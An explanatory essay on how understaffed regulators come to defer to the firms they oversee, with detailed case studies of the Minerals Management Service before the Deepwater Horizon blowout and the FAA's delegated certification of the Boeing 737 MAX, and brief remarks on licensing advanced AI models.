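# Under-resourced regulators and deference to the firms they oversee

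## How a shortage of staff can lead a regulator to defer

Regulatory deference occurs when a public authority accepts a firm's own data, judgement or test results instead of checking independently. Some deference is unavoidable, since no agency can repeat every test a manufacturer runs. It becomes dangerous when an agency's staff are too few or too inexperienced to tell which of the firm's statements need checking. The best-known American examples are the Minerals Management Service before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's failure to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. Proposals to license the most capable artificial intelligence models raise the same worry, because a new licensing body would probably start small and learn most of what it knows from the developers.

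A shortage of staff can also cause delay, since an overloaded reviewer can let submissions pile up instead of signing whatever arrives. Mastrodimos (2023) reports that US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, and Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, finds delay in fields including environmental protection, healthcare and finance. It is unclear what determines whether an understaffed agency approves easily or delays.

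### What a regulator does, and who holds the information

Regulators write rules, approve products or activities, inspect firms and punish breaches. Under approval regulation, such as licensing, a firm may not sell or use a product until the regulator approves it. This work takes capacity, meaning staff, skills, money, tools and access to firms' premises and records.

A firm nearly always knows more about its product than the regulator does. Its engineers designed the product, ran the tests and kept the files, while the reviewer sees only what the firm submits or the law lets her demand, and only as much as she has time to read. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, cites a study by Wendy Wagner and two co-authors of 39 rules on hazardous air pollutants at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Business interests filed 81% of the comments on the average rule. They also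 made an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency before it published a proposal, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Agency staff must by law answer every significant comment, so a large volume of comments takes up time they could have spent forming their own view. A firm can overwhelm a small office this way without saying anything false. The imbalance is probably worse in approvals, where outsiders often never see the file.

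### Three explanations of deference

The oldest explanation for deference is that regulation serves the industry's interests. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. His examples of such benefits were subsidies, price-fixing, curbs on substitutes and barriers against new rivals. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines to start since 1938, and he found that American states in the early 1930s set tighter weight limits on trucks where railways had more to lose from them. None of this concerns a safety reviewer who skips a test. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article did not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", though later writers attached it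 to him.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly, as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of that industry. They say anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted deliberately and with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Evidence that firms had a motive or gained from the policy is not enough. Lax enforcement can meet the test, and Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get rules or inspections weakened. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but think it is far more common for people to see capture where there is none.

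If an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, Shapiro would presume capture and let the agency rebut it. He would therefore presume that an office is captured if it approves every application because its staff have no time to read them. Carpenter and Moss would first look for evidence that the industry had brought about the approvals. Their test is better for this question because it separates leniency from its cause.

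A regulator may also defer because she has come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, attributes this "cultural capture" to regulators' trust in people they consider part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he mistook for one of the visitors, but who worked for the institution's existing regulator and replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak's stronger evidence comes from experiments on people who were not regulators. In one, players in a bargaining game offered more money to partners whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. The experiments do not establish whether such effects ever decided a bank rule, and Kwak (2016),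 in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that he cannot isolate them because regulators always have several reasons for what they do.

A regulator that lacks capacity can defer to a firm even without pressure from it or friendship with it. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model in which the firm holds most of the knowledge about what a policy would do, and the agency can learn only by watching the firm regulate itself. As the subject grows more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers. When the agency wants something different from the firm, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears the agency will use the results against it. An agency that takes a tougher attitude without expertise may therefore end up knowing less.

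Different evidence would support each explanation. If capacity is the cause, the same reviewer should be stricter in a quiet month than in a busy one, extra staff should reduce leniency, and a small firm without lobbyists should be treated as leniently as a large one. Leniency that follows a firm's political weight, or that begins after a documented approach to the agency's superiors, suggests that interest is the cause. If a shared outlook is the cause, leniency should persist when the agency hires more people from the same background and weaken when it hires outsiders. Staff should also dismiss warnings even when they have time to look into them.

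Real cases will often mix the three. Shapiro and Rena Steinzor examined the budgets of the five largest US health and safety agencies and found that four had received no significant increase since 1980, although their duties had grown. The exception was the Food and Drug Administration, whose extra money went to faster approval of new drugs. Shapiro counts budget cuts as a route to capture in their own right, because legislators friendly to business support the cuts and firms benefit from the weaker enforcement that follows. Overload can thus be the immediate cause of deference even when someone's interests led to the overload.

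### Two errors, noticed at different times

A reviewer can err by approving something dangerous, or by refusing or delaying something safe. The applicant notices a delay at once and can complain to legislators and the press, but nobody notices a bad approval until it causes harm. Suppose an unsafe product has a 2% chance of causing an accident in any year. There is then about a 90% chance that it causes none for five years, by which time the reviewer may well have changed jobs. After an accident, investigators reconstruct the file and the public learns who signed it, while nobody counts the safe products that a more cautious office would have held up. This should make regulators more lenient in quiet years and more cautious after a disaster.

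The closest formal treatment is Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), which studies the state commissions that set American electricity prices. In the model, only the utility knows whether its costs are high or low. The regulator receives an imperfect signal of those costs and must choose whether to be tough or generous. She wants to decide correctly and to have her peers think she is able. The utility announces that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out wrong and keep quiet about generous ones. An able regulator still follows her signal, but a less able one knows that a tough decision may expose her, so she sometimes ignores her signal and is generous. As a result, generous decisions become too common even without bribes.

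Leaver then tested this account against capture. If utilities bribe regulators, longer terms of office should mean fewer price reviews when costs are falling, because a bribe buys more from someone who stays longer. If regulators fear criticism, longer terms should mean more reviews. The data contradicted the capture prediction and fitted the other, and each additional year in the term was associated with a saving of roughly $20 a year for the average household. This evidence applies only in part to safety, because it concerns prices, where a wrongly generous decision doesn't cause an accident. Leaver's variable is personal ability, but the mechanism also fits a thinly staffed office, because an able reviewer with half the hours she needs also works from a poor signal.

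### A worked example of overload

A hypothetical office of ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year has 16,000 hours available. If it receives forty applications a year and a proper review of each takes 800 hours, it needs 32,000 hours, twice what it has.

An understaffed regulator can halve the depth of its reviews. Each of the 40 applications then gets 400 hours and a decision within the year, and the reviewers take on trust whatever they no longer have time to check. This is deference, but not yet rubber-stamping, which means approving an application without a review that could have led to refusal.

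The regulator can keep reviewing each application in the same depth. Its reviewers then clear 20 applications a year, and the backlog of applications past their due date grows by 20 a year. After three years the backlog is 60, and a new applicant waits three years before anyone opens the file.

The office can instead delegate half of the checks to the firms' employees, or to evaluators whom the firms pay. It could then clear all 40 applications if the delegates needed no supervision. If each ten hours of delegated work needs one hour of supervision, it clears about 36. The value of the arrangement depends on how freely the delegates can report problems at the firms that pay them.

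An example with invented figures illustrates the two errors. Four of the 40 products are dangerous, spread evenly through the pile. A full review catches three in four dangerous products, a half-length review catches one in two, and reviewers never refuse a safe product they have examined. If the regulator has not decided on a product within one year, the law's default rule applies, which may be permission, refusal or more time. The table gives first-year averages and leaves out the cost of supervision.

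| Response | Reviewed | The remainder | Dangerous products approved | Safe products refused or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the depth | 40 | None | 2 | 0 |
| Keep the depth, no deadline | 20 | 20 wait | 0.5 | 18 |
| Delegate half the work | 40 | None | 1 if delegates are as strict as staff, 2 if their checks are worthless | 0 |
| Keep the depth, default of permission | 20 | 20 approved unread | 2.5 | 0 |
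| Keep the depth, default of refusal | 20 | 20 refused unread | 0.5 | 18 |
| Keep the depth, default of more time | 20 | 20 wait | 0.5 | 18 |

If products are permitted by default, the office that does full reviews lets through 2.5 dangerous products, while the office that halves the length of its reviews lets through 2. A conscientious director therefore has a reason to shorten reviews, unless a half-length review catches fewer than three dangerous products in eight. She would do better still by choosing the products most likely to be dangerous for full review. If all four dangerous products were among the 20 she chose, only one would get through. But choosing well takes knowledge of the products, and the firms have most of that knowledge.

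Refusing applications by default protects the public but disadvantages applicants. The rejected firms apply again, so up to 60 applications arrive in the second year at an office that can handle 20, and the director comes under heavy pressure to shorten the reviews after all. If the office is instead given more time, the deadline becomes a formality. American law comes close to this where Congress has set no date. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* gives the general rule that an agency must act "within a reasonable time".

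Defaults also change what firms do before the deadline. In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton (2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict standards that would take effect automatically if the new consumer bureau issued no rules within eighteen months of opening. Lenders supplied large amounts of data, the bureau adjusted its fee limits for small loans, and nobody sued. For debit-card fees, Congress named no figure, so the banks had nothing to lose by attacking any rule. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, and the rule was still in litigation in early 2026. Lipton advocates strict defaults and chose both cases, and they concern rules rather than applications, but the incentive seems likely to carry over to applications. An applicant who will be refused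 if the regulator misses its deadline gains by handing over a complete file early, while one who will be approved by default benefits from a late or bulky file.

### Questions for each case

To tell whether a shortage of staff led a regulator to defer, to delay or to swing between the two, one needs answers to the following:

- How thin was capacity? Hours and skills measured against the workload say more than a headcount, and it helps to know who kept the budget small.
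- Who held the information, and could the regulator have obtained it from anyone other than the firm?
- What was the default if the regulator had not decided in time?
- Who pressed for speed? It may have been the firm, but legislators, ministers and the agency's own managers press too.
- Which error could people see at the time, the dangerous approval or the safe product stuck in the queue?

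## The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig working on it. Eleven men died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the US Interior Department, had approved the well and its design, and four days before the accident it approved BP's plan for closing the well. A single engineer in New Orleans reviewed the drilling permits for that part of the Gulf, several hundred a year.

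Three official reports supply most of the evidence. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) reconstructs the accident and BP's dealings with the agency. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) and the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) cover the agency as a whole, but both rely on the same fieldwork, in which a joint team interviewed more than 140 employees and surveyed nearly 400 in the summer of 2010. They therefore cannot corroborate each other, and many of their findings are opinions that staff gave just after the disaster.

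### Leasing, revenue and safety in one agency

MMS leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of what they produced, and regulated the safety of their drilling. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs this work, calls for "expeditious and orderly development", subject to environmental safeguards. The National Commission concluded that the agency had a built-in financial incentive to promote drilling, which conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe. Revenue came to depend on deeper and riskier wells, but oversight did not become correspondingly more sophisticated.

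Some of the agency's environmental specialists told the Safety Oversight Board that managers had changed or played down their findings to speed up approvals. Several said their managers believed an environmental evaluation should always end in a "green light". Staff also reported that, in some cases, performance plans and cash awards depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development approvals.

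### How a well won approval

A company that held a lease first filed an exploration plan. The Act required the department to approve the plan within thirty days unless it threatened serious harm that no modification could avoid. A plan was not approved automatically if the department missed the deadline, but thirty days left little time to study a particular site.

Federal law also requires an environmental review of government actions that may do harm, and *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander, 2011) counts the lease and permits BP obtained among them. For most exploration in the central and western Gulf, including Macondo, the agency avoided a separate study by using a "categorical exclusion", an advance decision that a whole class of projects does not need one. After the spill, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality examined the Macondo permits and wanted future reviews to show openly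 how they drew on earlier, broader studies. Because the exclusion was a standing policy, a larger staff that applied it would have skipped the same study.

The company also needed a spill response plan. The Gulf office handled about 170 of these, many of them more than 500 pages long. According to the Safety Oversight Board, reviewers mainly checked that each plan contained the required sections. They did not regularly verify the company's estimate of the worst possible discharge, although the response requirements depended on it. The Coast Guard, which would have to carry out the plans, often did not review them.

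An application for a permit to drill went next to an engineer in one of five district offices, and later changes needed further applications. The engineer could also grant a "departure", which let the company deviate from the regulations. The Inspector General counted 3,370 drilling applications that the Gulf region had approved since 2005, and one in five included at least one departure. Some departures lacked the required justification, and several let companies test their blind shear rams every 14 days instead of every 7. The rams are blades in the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well, that cut the drill pipe and seal the hole in an emergency.

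### The inspectors and engineers

The Safety Oversight Board counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, or one inspector for every 54. Accounts of the spill often cite about 60 inspectors and some 3,500 installations there. The Inspector General's total of 61 inspectors covers the whole country, including five in the Pacific region and one in Alaska. The five in the Pacific had 23 facilities between them.

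A management consultancy told MMS in 2007 that offshore oil production had risen by 185% since 1982, while the agency's staffing had dropped by 36% since 1983. On those figures, oil production per employee had grown to about four and a half times its earlier level. The number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009.

However, the number of sites to visit had not grown. According to the Inspector General, the number of rigs drilling in the Gulf fell from about 200 to about 100 in a decade, while the share in deep water rose from 19% to 37%. This implies that the number of deepwater rigs held steady at a little under 40. But the inspectors' work had become harder, because more of it involved complex deepwater equipment and about half of the production platforms were at least 20 years old.

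Permit engineers in the New Orleans district faced a 71% rise in requests to modify wells between 2005 and 2009, from 1,246 to 2,136. One employee said companies were plugging vulnerable wells before the next hurricane because plugging an intact well cost about $100,000, while repairing and plugging a hurricane-damaged one cost $10 million to $15 million. The district received ten more requests a week than it could process. The engineer responsible for work on existing wells estimated the backlog at 400 requests and was working weekends and an extra hour each weekday, with no time for training or leave.

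The drilling engineer's workload is harder to measure because the Chief Counsel's team says only that it was several hundred permits a year. If the engineer had 400 applications and 1,600 working hours a year, he or she could spend four hours on each, on average.

Lack of skill made the shortage worse. In the joint survey, only 39% of inspectors thought their training was sufficient, nearly half did not, and the rest were neutral. New inspectors learned on the job from colleagues for between two months and two and a half years, and took no exam at the end. Some told the Inspector General that they relied on company representatives to explain the equipment on a platform. One had taken a certification course at the Bureau of Land Management, which inspects onshore wells, and reported having "learned more in that 1 year than in 9 years with MMS".

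Pay and promotion prospects gave experienced inspectors little reason to stay. An ordinary inspector's pay topped out at GS-11, a middle grade on the federal scale, and oil companies paid more. Inspectors also had no prospect of promotion above the district office. Yet managers denied them help with student loans, saying the job was not difficult to fill, and the agency's staffing plan classed contracting and personnel specialists as "mission-critical" but not inspectors.

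These limits affected how often inspectors visited rigs. Gulf staff acknowledged a policy of inspecting each drilling rig once a month, though nobody could produce it in writing. With about 100 rigs operating, that would have meant about 1,200 inspections a year. The region did 561 drilling inspections in 2009, or about one per rig every nine weeks.

### Deference in the rules and on the platforms

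Some of the agency's deference was built into its regulations, which incorporated standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The agency cited fewer than 80 of the institute's roughly 240 standards on exploration and development, but the Safety Oversight Board doubted that the agency had enough experts to judge which ones deserved adoption. New rules took years, and in the meantime engineers handled unfamiliar technology through case-by-case exceptions.

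Reviewers rarely questioned what a company wrote in its application. Companies had to submit charts predicting underground pressures, but staff told the Chief Counsel's team that they did not review the data or compare it with results from neighbouring wells. The staff knew of no application that the agency had rejected because of a doubtful prediction about conditions below the seabed.

In several instances staff did notice risks in the Macondo design, or saw advantages in features BP had left out, but said nothing. They saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules. One said that if he recommended for or against a design, he might be held responsible for any problems it caused. His fear was similar to that of the electricity regulators Leaver studied, who gave way because they feared public criticism of a tough decision.

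Inspections followed a checklist of more than 800 possible violations. A production inspection could involve reading up to 34 company reports to confirm that the company had done its own safety tests. In 2008 two districts began visiting low-risk platforms only every other year, although the law requires an annual inspection. The agency intended to rely on the companies' self-inspections in the years between, but the Inspector General found that it never required companies to send them in.

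Fewer than 3% of Gulf inspections in 2009 were unannounced, partly because Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities. Several inspectors said that companies stopped work in certain areas while they were on board.

When inspectors wrote up a violation, the company could ask the district manager to withdraw it. Inspectors told the Safety Oversight Board that managers sometimes gave companies the benefit of the doubt, and an inspector who disagreed had no effective way to appeal the decision. One new inspector issued several citations on his first day on a platform. The company called to complain of his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office.

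Gulf inspectors nevertheless issued 2,298 citations in 2009 and shut down whole facilities 121 times. Only 87 of the citations went forward for possible fines, which the law capped at $35,000 per violation per day. Many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run a facility, so a shutdown was a more serious penalty than a fine. The agency did only 50 follow-up inspections to see whether companies had fixed the problems.

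### BP's last changes to Macondo

BP filed more than ten drilling applications for the well. In October 2009 and January 2010 it asked to test some of the seals in the blowout preventer at lower pressures than the regulations normally required, and MMS agreed both times. The Chief Counsel's team considered these concessions consistent with industry practice. But on 10 March 2010 MMS refused a request to postpone a scheduled test of the preventer.

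On 14 and 15 April BP submitted three applications for the last length of steel pipe that would line the well, and MMS approved all of them. In the first, BP gave the pipe's width as 7 inches on one page and 9 inches on another, while the drawing showed a tapered pipe with a section of each width. In all three, BP stated that it would pump 150 cubic feet of cement, about 26 barrels, to fix the pipe in place. It actually planned to pump 60 barrels, and 26 would have been far below the agency's minimum.

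BP's final request, on 16 April, was about "temporary abandonment", which means sealing a finished well until the company returns to produce from it. Regulations required the top of the upper cement plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the sea floor. BP wanted to put it 3,000 feet down and gave its reasons in 40 words. The main reason was to protect the place where it would later install a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the top of the steel pipe in position. MMS granted the request in less than 90 minutes.

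The depth mattered because BP's procedure replaced 8,300 feet of mud with much lighter seawater before the crew set the plug. Mud is the heavy fluid drillers use to fill a well, and its weight holds back the oil and gas. Replacing the mud first left the cement at the bottom as the only barrier inside the well.

The official who granted the request had spoken to BP first. He thought it was a good idea to install the sleeve at this stage, but he admitted to the Chief Counsel's team that he had no training or expertise in the procedure. Neither he nor the regulations addressed the reliance on a single barrier, the loss of pressure from removing the mud, or whether the crew could set the plug first. He relied on BP's explanation because he could not have assessed it himself. Ten more hours would not have helped him much without advice from someone who understood the equipment.

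### What the investigators tied to the blowout

The technical cause was that the cement at the bottom of the well failed to seal off the oil and gas. The Chief Counsel's team traced this and the other technical failures to poor management at BP, at Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and at Transocean, which operated the rig. The team listed the abandonment procedure as a factor that raised the risk, because the crew removed the mud before adding a second barrier. The agency's approval of 16 April is therefore more closely connected to the accident than any other it gave for Macondo.

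The investigators also found that the regulations did not address many of the main risk factors. The rules did not require testing of the cement mixture or mention the foamed cement that BP used. Most notably, they did not require a negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. Experts agreed that a well like Macondo needed this test.

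BP had told MMS that it would carry out this test, and did so on the day of the blowout. The results clearly showed a leak, but BP's supervisors on the rig accepted an implausible theory from the Transocean crew that explained it away. A rule that only required the test would therefore have changed nothing. The supervisors had no clear criteria for judging the results, so requiring BP to submit a procedure and pass criteria in advance might have helped.

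Other failings had little or no connection with the accident. BP corrected most of the errors in its applications before going ahead, and none of the errors had consequences. Parts of the blowout preventer were last certified in 2000, although they needed recertification every three to five years. An MMS inspector who visited on 1 April did not mention this, and certification was not on the checklist. But oil and gas had already passed the preventer by the time the crew activated it, so better certification could not have prevented the explosion, though a preventer that sealed the well might still have limited the spill.

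The Chief Counsel said, "Just putting more inspectors on the Deepwater Horizon would not have prevented this blowout." The Inspector General reviewed the permit process and found no evidence that the heavier workload had led to improper approvals.

That second finding is weaker than it sounds. The same office found departures without the required justification, and said it could not evaluate whether such approvals were appropriate. Nor could it determine whether the alternative procedures were as safe as the ones they replaced. An auditor will have trouble proving that any particular approval was wrong if the agency keeps poor records of its reasons.

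### Capture, shared outlook or lack of capacity

The agency's ethics scandals made capture the popular explanation. Its royalty-in-kind programme took the government's share in oil and gas instead of cash. Before the spill, investigators had found that the programme's staff had accepted improper favours and sometimes had affairs with industry officials. But the programme did not approve wells, and Salazar was already closing it. The Chief Counsel's team looked for ethical lapses behind the blowout and found none.

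The ordinary work of the district offices provides better evidence of industry pressure. Companies complained about strict inspectors, and their staff told inspectors that they would lose a bonus or a job if their company was cited. Some companies called one district after another until they found an engineer who would approve their request. All of this was deliberate, as Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires, and it sometimes worked. But nobody counted how often managers withdrew a justified citation after a complaint, so the evidence does not establish the consistent effect that the definition also requires.

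Leniency also did not simply increase with a company's size. The agency refused a request from BP, one of the largest operators, in March 2010. Some environmental staff told the Safety Oversight Board that managers might scale back assessments for smaller operators because they considered the recommended measures too expensive. A theory based on political influence would predict more leniency for larger operators.

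Elizabeth Birnbaum, who directed MMS from 2009 until May 2010, thought the problem was systemic. According to the Ecological Society of America, she thought it could stem from many regulators living in the same communities as the people they regulated, and she suggested rotating inspectors regularly. The fieldwork offers some support for this explanation. One inspector arrived at a platform to find that the company had flown in his brother, who worked for it elsewhere, to act as compliance officer. He declined to inspect the platform with his brother present, which suggests that personal ties did not always determine how inspectors acted.

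Lack of capacity also helps explain why MMS staff shared a background with the industry they regulated. MMS had no proper training programme, so it looked for recruits who already knew the equipment, and most of them came from the oil industry.

The clearest evidence that capacity mattered comes from comparing the agency's Gulf and Pacific regions, which operated under the same statute. The Pacific region, with one inspector for about every five facilities, carried out roughly eight production inspections per facility in 2009, compared with about one in the Gulf. It made 92% of its inspections without notice, and its inspectors had a written manual and laptops. The comparison is imperfect because the Pacific region had only six operators, while the Gulf had about a hundred. Some Pacific inspectors also complained that their managers cared more about the number of inspections than their quality.

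The New Orleans office took 90 minutes over one request while hundreds of others waited for about two months, and capacity alone does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is the cost of delay. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the Deepwater Horizon, and a company with a rig standing by will press hard for an answer. The engineers had to be available around the clock, and the office took 15 to 20 calls a week outside working hours. For security reasons they could not consult the permit database from home, so the urgent requests, which often came from active operations, got the least scrutiny. One engineer described making an educated guess without a technical drawing.

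The staff shortage was partly a choice. Successive governments wanted the oil revenue but did not fund safety staff to match, and the agency's managers did not rank inspectors among the posts they most needed to fill. A definition of capture that requires action by the industry fits this case poorly, because the government had its own financial interest in quick approvals.

### After the spill

The Interior Department first stopped deepwater drilling in May 2010. A court blocked that order, and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a new suspension on 12 July. During the suspension, an operator asked the on-call engineer in New Orleans for permission to depart from drilling requirements and was told to wait. The operator then got approval from the Houma district. New Orleans refused again, but the operator went ahead, and the agency shut the facility down the next day.

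Salazar lifted the suspension in October, but the agency did not issue its first new deepwater drilling permit until the end of February 2011. Companies now had to include their procedures and criteria for negative pressure tests in their applications, so the same few engineers had more to review. The engineer in charge of the New Orleans backlog said closer scrutiny since the accident had made it worse. The office, which had earlier accepted too much on trust, was now delaying work and had not yet added many staff.

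The House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), a staff report under a Republican majority, criticised the breadth of the drilling moratorium, the delay in issuing permits and the administration's haste in reorganising the Minerals Management Service.

That reorganisation began on 19 May 2010, when Salazar ordered that the agency's three jobs be separated. A month later he replaced MMS with an interim bureau. Revenue collection moved to another part of the department first. In October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. The interim bureau's director, Bromwich (2011), pointed out that his staff had to design this overhaul while still overseeing the industry.

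Separating the jobs removed the most obvious conflict of interest but did not add any petroleum engineers. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) reported that the department had finished the reorganisation but still faced challenges in carrying out its new requirements. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan asks whether the American response was effective or symbolic, and warns that symbolic measures can give the false impression that the underlying problems have gone. The permit of 16 April suggests that the new safety bureau needed reviewers who could tell when a company's explanation was incomplete, but it had to compete with oil companies to hire them.

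## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. Both were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a model that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified in March 2017. On both flights a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the plane's nose down by moving the stabiliser, a control surface at the tail. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, and by the end of the certification it had delegated most of the work to Boeing employees. The AI company Anthropic has proposed an FAA-style regime for its own industry, and that regime could have the same weaknesses.

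The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. They also drew on the Transportation Department's inspector general and on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes. The staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", but their evidence on MCAS mostly concerns information that never reached the right people.

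### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for each new design and an airworthiness certificate for each plane before delivery. For a new version of an existing aircraft, it can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA examines the changes and the areas they affect. The MAX 8 was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing therefore avoided some newer requirements. For example, the FAA let it leave out a crew alerting system that has been common on newly certified types since 1982, because the agency accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

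The manufacturer must show that a design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate such findings, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, some of them employees of the manufacturer, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole company. An experienced company chooses the members of its own ODA unit, with little FAA involvement. At Boeing these members, called authorised representatives, were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

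ODA also reduced contact between the short-staffed FAA and the representatives, who knew the aircraft best. Boeing managers and advisers now decided which of the representatives' questions to pass on to the FAA's specialists. The House committee explains that the change was partly meant to save the specialists time by limiting the enquiries they received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to clarify a documented way of showing compliance, and that this prevented them from freely raising concerns.

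### Twenty-four engineers and 1,500 representatives

The FAA's Boeing office in Seattle had 45 employees, according to the joint review. Only six of its 24 engineers were senior, and Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. The inspector general counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. If all 24 engineers had spent 1,600 hours a year only on supervision, they could have given each representative about half an hour a week. In practice they had less time because they also did certification work.

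The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. According to the joint review, those on the MAX may have been too little involved to judge whether the aircraft complied. In a later staff survey, an FAA employee said that meetings with Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

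The FAA had received warnings about its oversight before it certified the MAX in March 2017. In 2011 the inspector general reported that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce ODA rules. In 2015 the inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive process for deciding how many staff ODA oversight required, and that its inspectors and engineers often recorded paperwork errors instead of safety problems. In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff wrote that the Seattle office was concentrating on Boeing's certification needs and devoting few resources to oversight. They said a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

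ODA was meant to let companies handle well-understood features so that FAA engineers could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The safety documents on MCAS were among the items it first kept and later handed over to Boeing.

Such a high share was not unusual. According to the inspector general, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. The joint review team was more surprised that the FAA had let Boeing accept many of the certification plans, which set out how a company will show compliance. The team did not think this was common at other manufacturers, although it had not examined them exhaustively.

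### MCAS from the simulator to the pilot manual

Boeing developed MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than the previous 737's and in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A pilot could stop MCAS by switching off electric power to the stabiliser, but had to recognise the problem first.

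In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

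In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe the software. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS within the company but to tell outsiders that the software was an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had merely decided to keep using the name, and did not mention the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

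Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required this training for pilots switching from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. In March 2016 its programme leaders approved a change that let the software move the stabiliser further at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet an FAA requirement for handling near a stall. Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse the effects of possible failures after the change. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could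 activate repeatedly. He also did not know about the ten-second simulator result.

A few hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and officials in the FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed. They did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with this request.

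The Seattle office that oversaw Boeing did not know about the redesign either, because Boeing had not updated the certification plans. FAA test pilots in a third office knew because they took part in flight tests that the redesign affected, but they did not tell the other two offices.

During a test flight in June 2016, a Boeing pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim because MCAS kept activating. A representative raised concerns about this and about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted those concerns. Boeing concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The representative did not inform the FAA.

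Another reason MCAS received less scrutiny from the FAA was that neither Boeing nor the agency classed the software as safety-critical. Boeing had recognised in its own hazard assessments that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Dan Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, acknowledged the classification failure to Congress in May 2019.

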